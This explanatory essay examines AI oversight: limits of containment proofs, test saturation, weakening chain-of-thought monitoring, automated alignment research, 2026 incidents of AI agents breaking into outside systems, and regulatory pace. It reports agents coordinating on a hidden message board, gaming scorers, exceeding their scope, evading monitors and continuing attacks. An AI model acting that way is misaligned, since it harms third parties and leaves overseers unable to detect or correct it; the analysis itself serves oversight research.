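Some computer scientists think perfect oversight is impossible in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) offered a proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether running any program on any input would harm people. Given a harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then harms people if T finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

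The proof is about a checker that is never wrong and always reaches a verdict. A checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know" is possible, and an overseer can refuse to run any program it does not clear. This would block some harmless programs, perhaps including very useful ones, but it would not let a harmful one through.

People can also settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss *busy beavers*, tiny programs for an idealised computer that write as much as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them. When the preprint appeared, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case.

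Engineers already use mathematical proofs to check some safety-critical software, such as train-scheduling programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for narrow classes of programs, whereas a superintelligent system would be a general program with the whole state of the world as its input. They are probably right that nobody will prove such a system safe in every situation, but they also concede that nobody has proved this of phone apps, which people use every day with good reason. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, likewise objects that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

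The proof shows that people will have to rely partly on evidence from tests. But it applies as much to the simple programs of 1950 as to any future AI, so it cannot show that oversight gets worse as systems become more capable.

### When the tests run out

A test can measure a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. This is why METR's time horizons become unreliable above 16 hours. If a test contains only ten tasks that would take an expert longer than 16 hours, and a model completes five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent.

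Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in just over a year. Someone would then have to spend a month on a task of that length to measure how long it takes a person. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore doubles the work needed for each human comparison.

When a test has become too easy for a model, the developer still learns that the model is at least capable enough to do the hardest tasks. A cautious developer can then assume that the model is dangerous and guard it accordingly. But the developer can no longer tell whether the model is slightly or far too capable for its safeguards.

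Failures in a model's conduct can also be hard to test for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. To be 95 percent confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run lasts two days, running them one after another would take more than 16 years, and the developer can only shorten this by running many copies at once.

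### When models behave differently under test

All these tests depend on models behaving much the same when nobody is testing them. Models may stop doing so if they learn to recognise tests. In some of their experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being evaluated.

One way to check a model is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This can reveal a bad intention that isn't apparent in the final answer. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers and others described this method in a 2025 paper as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

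OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra suggests that concerns about monitoring more capable models were justified. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical report as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

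Astra nevertheless behaved better than Sol in tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. After one of the summer's incidents, OpenAI also designed a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to Astra's launch page, Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

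The evasion results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. Still, its conduct may look better partly because its reasoning is less informative. If a monitor catches half as large a share of bad behaviour, it will raise half as many flags even if the model behaves no better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and the scope test measured what the models did. But a given number of flags is less reassuring than it used to be. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

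### AI as overseer and safety researcher

The main reply to these worries is that AI can do much of the overseeing. AI reviewers do not run out of attention as people do, and a developer can add more of them as the work grows. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its code review to AI, with no visible jump in reverts. AI can also do the research that makes models safer, and the evidence for this is surprisingly good.

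Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, built *automated alignment researchers* from Claude Opus 4.8. They asked these agents to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattering the user (*sycophancy*), made-up claims and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and posted its score for the other agents to build on.

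For each failure, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score they had closed. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

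For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

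According to the paper, the contest was uneven. The agents could try an idea, see the result and revise it, which is how most research gets done, but the human researchers could not. The agents' reported result is also overstated, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and some of those scores were lucky. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas. The experiment shows that persistent trial and error can beat a good first guess when each trial takes few resources, but not that the agents have better judgement than people.

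In an early follow-up that comes closer to what developers would need, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker model did well, but the score covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The two models are also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

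### What people would have to trust

Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines the wider plan and focuses on questions that need human judgement, such as whether good scores in an honesty test mean that a more advanced model will be honest in use. Experts may disagree on such questions, and people may make systematic errors in judging them.

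The plan has each generation of AI help establish that the next one is safe, so people must be able to trust the first generation not to work secretly against them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AI systems that do research honestly could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers do not think to look for.

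Studies can also share the same error. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance is about 5 percent. Studies by copies of one AI model are likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same weights and training.

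The experiment by Chen and colleagues has this weakness. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. But the agents, the monitor that approved their code, and the model that later confirmed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. If agent and monitor share a blind spot, the true rate is higher. Monitors from another developer would reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much if the developers train on similar data.

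Human science has the same problems. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory showed otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment research may not get the chance to correct its mistakes, since the experiment that exposes one could be the release of a dangerous model. They do not measure how often automated research would go wrong in this way, so their argument is a reason to test the plan before relying on it. They suggest giving AI researchers projects that people have already finished but the models have not seen, so that people can check the results against known answers.

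Even trustworthy AI researchers might not close the gap between human oversight and AI capability. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because gains in capability are easier to measure. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and could be scored on a benchmark. The same agents would get far fewer attempts at fixing a failure that appears only after days of work.

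## How long it took to notice and answer the AI incidents of 2026

Overseers must also notice trouble in time to stop it. In several 2026 incidents, AI agents got into computer systems they had no permission to use, usually while a developer or its partner was testing them. The table shows how many days passed before the developer recognised what had happened and before the public heard of it. It gives a range where the start or end date is known only to the month.

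| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Response | Made public | Days to recognition | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | Tests stopped July 19–20 | July 21 | 9 | 10 |
| First three Claude incidents | April (earliest) | July 24 | Tests stopped July 23 | July 30 | 85–114 | 91–120 |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | Wider search of records | September | 182–242 | 213–272 |
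| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June | – | – | September | – | 63–121 |
| Google's Gemini in a partner's test | May | – | – | September | – | 93–152 |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | By September 25 | Run stopped | By September 25 | 5 at most | 5 at most |

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI traces the trouble to May in its technical report. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared software server, and others began to use the server as a message board. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and found that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call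 traced the activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it.

On July 5, after the agents overloaded the server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and had a rebuilt server running early on July 6. Agents reached the internet again within 47 hours.

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen unauthorised internet access about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and had an alert 14 days before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Much of this delay was organisational, because people inside OpenAI had seen the message board but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what it meant.

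On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own systems only on July 20, after an alert about them led investigators to stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

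That alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool, and took control of part of its cloud infrastructure. The response was quick by human standards, but much of the damage was done before it began. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

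Hugging Face was quicker. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. That was about 58 hours after data first leaked from Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's chronology, but four and a half days after the first action in Hugging Face's chronology.

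An AI-based system flagged the attack, and Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually have taken days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

Even this defence was slower than the attack. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its part, about 17 times as long.

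### What METR found in the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is based on an analysis of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

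An agent started the board on the evening of July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Someone reviewing the logs weekly could have missed all of this.

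Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but OpenAI describes agents searching for solutions. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

METR's investigation supports OpenAI's account of the attack better than its account of the response. It concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the dates of the missed warnings come from the company's own report. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information,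 but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

They also don't know why many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off the last of the activity. The attack might have been larger if those runs hadn't happened to stop.

### Months without anyone looking

The delays at Anthropic were much longer. The company began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. It notified the organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30.

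The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic did not notice it for about three months, then found it within one day of looking. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and they had not noticed either. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen systems ran the package before the registry's own security system removed it about an hour later.

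Much of the three-month delay therefore reflects how little anyone was looking, which a developer can change. But the first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic found it in August in an overlooked batch of transcripts, while gathering material for METR. The model had tried to abandon its task, but a flaw in the test prevented it, and the session ended only when it ran out of computing budget. Reuters reported the disclosure in September.

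Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's later assessment, a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the transcripts, provided that Claude is good at recognising its own misconduct.

### The remaining incidents

The incident involving an OpenAI agent and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June and became public in September, two to four months later. The Gemini incident happened in May, while a partner was testing the model, and was confirmed in September, three to five months later. These intervals include the time taken both to discover the incidents and to disclose them, so they are weaker evidence of slow detection than Anthropic's dates.

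OpenAI published an account of the September 20 incident within five days, half the time it needed in July. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in a training run had contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and was also pausing other work on its most capable models. Although disclosure was faster, the incident followed two months of work on containment, so the company still could not reliably prevent such incidents.

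### Amodei's warning

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal. But he argues that the next such group of agents, if more capable and equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. Within 6 to 12 months of the essay, or between March and September 2027, he says such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

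Amodei's warning assumes that capability keeps growing quickly, that misalignment does not fall much, and that defenders remain too slow. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in twelve. Nobody knows how much more damage a group of agents could do with a time horizon eight times as long, so the incident cannot confirm his dates.

Misalignment may be falling. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is real progress if it holds outside the simulation, but Anthropic is cautious about whether it will. Even a 30 percent rate would leave people unprotected against a group of hundreds of agents, because a few willing ones may be enough to cause severe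 harm.

Defenders may also get faster. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging dangerous behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. That hour is much shorter than the 13 hours the agents needed to spread. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The rule to pause when in doubt matters at least as much as the faster alert, because on June 27 the alert worked but staff let the test continue.

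It is easier to design a monitor for a known incident than for a future one. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but that a separate set, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as happening in a simulation.

### Misconfigured tests and missing safeguards

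Others draw less alarming conclusions from the attack. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The models also ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test.

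All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one partner, Irregular. A misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies, left the test machines connected to the internet although Claude had been told they were not. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the incidents as one problem with how the tests were supplied, not four independent failures of models. Tondapu, in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, stresses that none of this happened in ordinary consumer use.

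These are good reasons not to expect a customer's chatbot to start breaking into companies, but misconfiguration explains less than Anthropic first thought. In July, the company considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by an internal research model that stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

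Another incident fits the milder reading less well. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, although it again ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

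Developers deliberately remove safeguards in these tests to measure what a model can do. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to released products, but a fairly good guide to how developers handle their most capable models before release.

### Why the incidents do not give a rate

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The wider search brought the total to seven runs in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the second search included many records from outside cybersecurity testing. Neither rate measures how often a model would break into a real system if it had the chance.

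The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued in the summer that disclosures by two companies within nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Axios has since reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by agents across all major AI companies. These reports make it hard to blame one company, but they don't show how often such incidents happen.

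The delays in the table are not a fair sample either. The table omits incidents that nobody has discovered, which makes typical detection look faster than it is. It also omits most attempts that a monitor stopped within minutes, because they rarely make the news, and this makes detection look slower. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If the logs also recorded the attempts that monitors stopped, they would show which distortion is larger.

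## How quickly governments and societies adapt

A developer that discovers a break-in can stop its tests the same day. Governments act mostly through laws, which take far longer to pass. Societies adapt as millions of people and firms change how they work, and nobody can impose a deadline on that.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take, because it sets a date for each group of duties.

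| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 21, 2021 | – |
| Act enters into force | August 1, 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2, 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission gains power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
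| High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

*General-purpose* models, such as GPT-5 or Claude, can do many kinds of task. The *high-risk* duties cover particular uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers, and AI in products such as medical devices.

At least four models set a new record on METR's time horizons between the Act's proposal and its entry into force: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At least ten more did so in the next two years, before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on such models: o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. That is about one every ten weeks. Over those two years, the longest time horizon grew from less than 20 minutes to at least 16 hours.

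The long negotiation gave lawmakers time to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal lacked. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A faster legislature might have passed a law that left out the models people now worry about most. The final Act also lets the Commission update some details without a new law, including the amount of training compute above which it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

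In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the postponement took effect on July 27, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The postponement took only about eight months to become law, but working out what a compliant system should look like was slower, and more votes in parliament would not have sped that up.

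If time horizons double every four months, they will grow sixteenfold during the 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems. The danger from a program that sorts job applications doesn't grow in proportion, and for such uses the main harm of the delay is that people go without protection for longer. The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material starting December 2, 2026. The EU can evidently tighten its rules in about a year when the harm is obvious and hardly anyone defends the practice.

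### The evidence dilemma

Most dangers of advanced AI are less obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an *evidence dilemma* for policymakers. Rules adopted early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first and be impossible to undo. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control, except that researchers have less time to learn, because developers may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

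Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and, if real, a 30 percent chance of causing a loss of 20 units in the coming year unless a rule prevents it. The expected loss from waiting a year is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6 units. If the rule itself causes a loss of 1 unit a year, waiting is better. But if faster progress raises the chance of the loss that year from 30 to 60 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 1.2 units and acting is better, even though the evidence that the danger is real has not changed. If the early rule has only a 50 percent chance of working, however, its expected benefit falls to 0.6 units and waiting is better again.

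The case for regulating AI early, while evidence is weak, is stronger when progress is fast and weaker when little is known about which rules work, so both sides of the debate can have a point.

Rules that produce evidence avoid part of the dilemma. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can lead to years of inaction, and they recommend policies that help governments learn more. Incident reporting is one example, and the log that METR wants companies to keep would serve the same purpose. Such rules impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small, but they inform people about harm rather than prevent it.

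Governments can also agree in advance to impose a safeguard once a test shows that a model has a given ability. This saves time when the evidence arrives. It works only if the test can still measure the newest models, and many current tests can no longer do so.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions have more time to adapt than the pace of new models would lead people to expect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Most of the economic and social effects come in the last two stages, whose speed depends on how quickly people's habits and institutions change.

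The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals reason to test new systems for a long time before relying on them, and regulators reason to require such testing.

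"Normal" here means comparable to electricity and the internet, not harmless or unimportant. This view implies that governments should mainly build *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, and avoid drastic restrictions on who may develop AI.

AI may, however, spread faster than electric motors did, because nobody has to lay new cables for a chatbot and an AI agent might do some of the reorganising itself. New firms that build their work around AI from the start also have no old habits to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is not the same as using it. They cite Altman's figure that, nearly a year after OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users used one on a given day.

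A deeper disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several contributors to AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The case for having decades to adapt therefore depends partly on a forecast that such systems are not close.

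### What firms are doing

So far, US firms seem to be adopting AI at a fairly normal pace. The share that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use it. This projection may be too slow, because adoption often speeds up once a technology is established. But if AI time horizons double every four months, they quadruple in eight months, whereas the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth over the same length of time.

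The Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, so it hides how much large employers are doing. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Companies seem to be buying AI faster than they learn to profit from it, as early buyers of electric motors did.

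Software development is a large exception. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied changed rapidly. Programmers already work on computers, can test the results quickly and rarely need a regulator's permission. AI has spread fastest in the industry that builds it because frontier developers have these same advantages and earlier access to the best models.

### Danger before release

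Slow adoption helps limit dangers that come from widespread use, such as job losses or bad medical decisions, but it does much less about dangers that arise inside a developer. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July even though Hugging Face had not adopted them, and caution about new products could not have kept them out. Recursive self-improvement likewise requires only one company to adopt AI thoroughly.

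Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by distinguishing a system's capability from its power to affect the world. They argue that people can limit that power with monitoring and with *least privilege*, a security rule that gives a program only the access its task requires. Hugging Face's AI-assisted defence is evidence that such safeguards can work. But OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack, so a developer may need these safeguards before it has had time to learn from its mistakes. In *Common Ground*, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

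European law gives regulators a limited view of AI models and systems before release. The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts one on the market, and it largely exempts earlier research and testing. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the compute threshold for systemic risk. The Commission may therefore know about a large model before its training ends, but it would still depend on the developer to find out what the model does in internal tests.

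### A fast response: the move to post-quantum cryptography

In December 2026, governments and companies responded quickly to a discovery that AI developers had disclosed to them. Much of today's encryption, including the widely used RSA and elliptic-curve methods, relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, though no such computer exists yet. *Post-quantum cryptography* replaces these methods with ones that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers, and the US standards body NIST has published standards for it since 2024.

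On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed a faster transition.

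#### What the AI companies had found

Many news reports linked the warning to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, in which unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. Both use *structured lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent cryptographers who had received the results on November 16, explains that the attack matters mainly because of how the computation it requires scales.

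If each part of the lattice has size n, the cost of an attack might grow like 2^n, so doubling n would square the cost. For a fixed number of parts, the new attack's cost grows more like n^(log n). Going from n = 256 to n = 512 then multiplies the cost by only about 130,000, ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2. But the real standards keep n at 256 and add parts for extra security. Even for their smallest versions, the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical.

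Anthropic's result is unlikely to explain the agencies' hurry, because it concerns the new encryption methods, while the NSA wants people to abandon the old ones and still recommends the lattice standards. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the companies' private disclosures went beyond what was already public.

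One candidate is P-256, a common elliptic-curve method. On December 3, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, if they use P-256 keys. UA.News' *Chrome перестанет доверять части HTTPS-сертификатов 15 марта*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source about a possible break of P-256. This is hearsay, and Google's choice may have a more ordinary explanation, since the NSA's older list of approved methods also omits P-256. The public evidence shows that AI discoveries prompted the warning, but it does not show which ones.

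#### What has changed

Companies moved their deadlines within a day. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, moved its target for a full transition from 2029 to 2027. Government deadlines have moved less. The main US deadlines date from a June executive order, which requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. The NSA's rule that new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027 also predates the warning. In Britain, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to complete their most urgent work by January 2031, according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Ignore This* (2026).

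Much of the transition was under way before December. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73 percent of people's browser connections to Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption, but only 18 percent of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites, supported it. Even the post-quantum connections used older methods to verify who was at the other end. Certificates to replace those methods should be available in early 2027.

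Chrome can set a deadline barely three months away because websites renew their certificates frequently. About a quarter of the valid certificates Chrome trusts depend on an affected authority, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*, but more than 99 percent of those will expire before March. The change is also smaller than a move to post-quantum cryptography, since Chrome will still accept authorities that use P-384 or RSA-4096, which a large enough quantum computer could also break.

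#### Why this was easier than regulating AI

The agencies asked people to act on evidence they would not publish, but the evidence dilemma was unusually mild here. Organisations needed to make the change eventually, so a false alarm would mostly mean they made it sooner than necessary. Waiting could do permanent damage, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The remedy also existed, and in 2022 the US government had set 2035 as its target for the transition, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Pushing Agencies for ‘Quantum-Readiness’ Roadmap*. A few companies, such as Google and Cloudflare, can also change the way much of the internet works without waiting for a law.

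Without that preparation, the response would probably have been much slower. An earlier move between encryption standards, from Triple DES to AES, took 23 years, according to a NIST figure cited by Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells help with such transitions. Regulators of frontier AI have no comparable remedy ready, and a rule that restrained the most capable models would cost developers far more than an upgrade they already expected to make.

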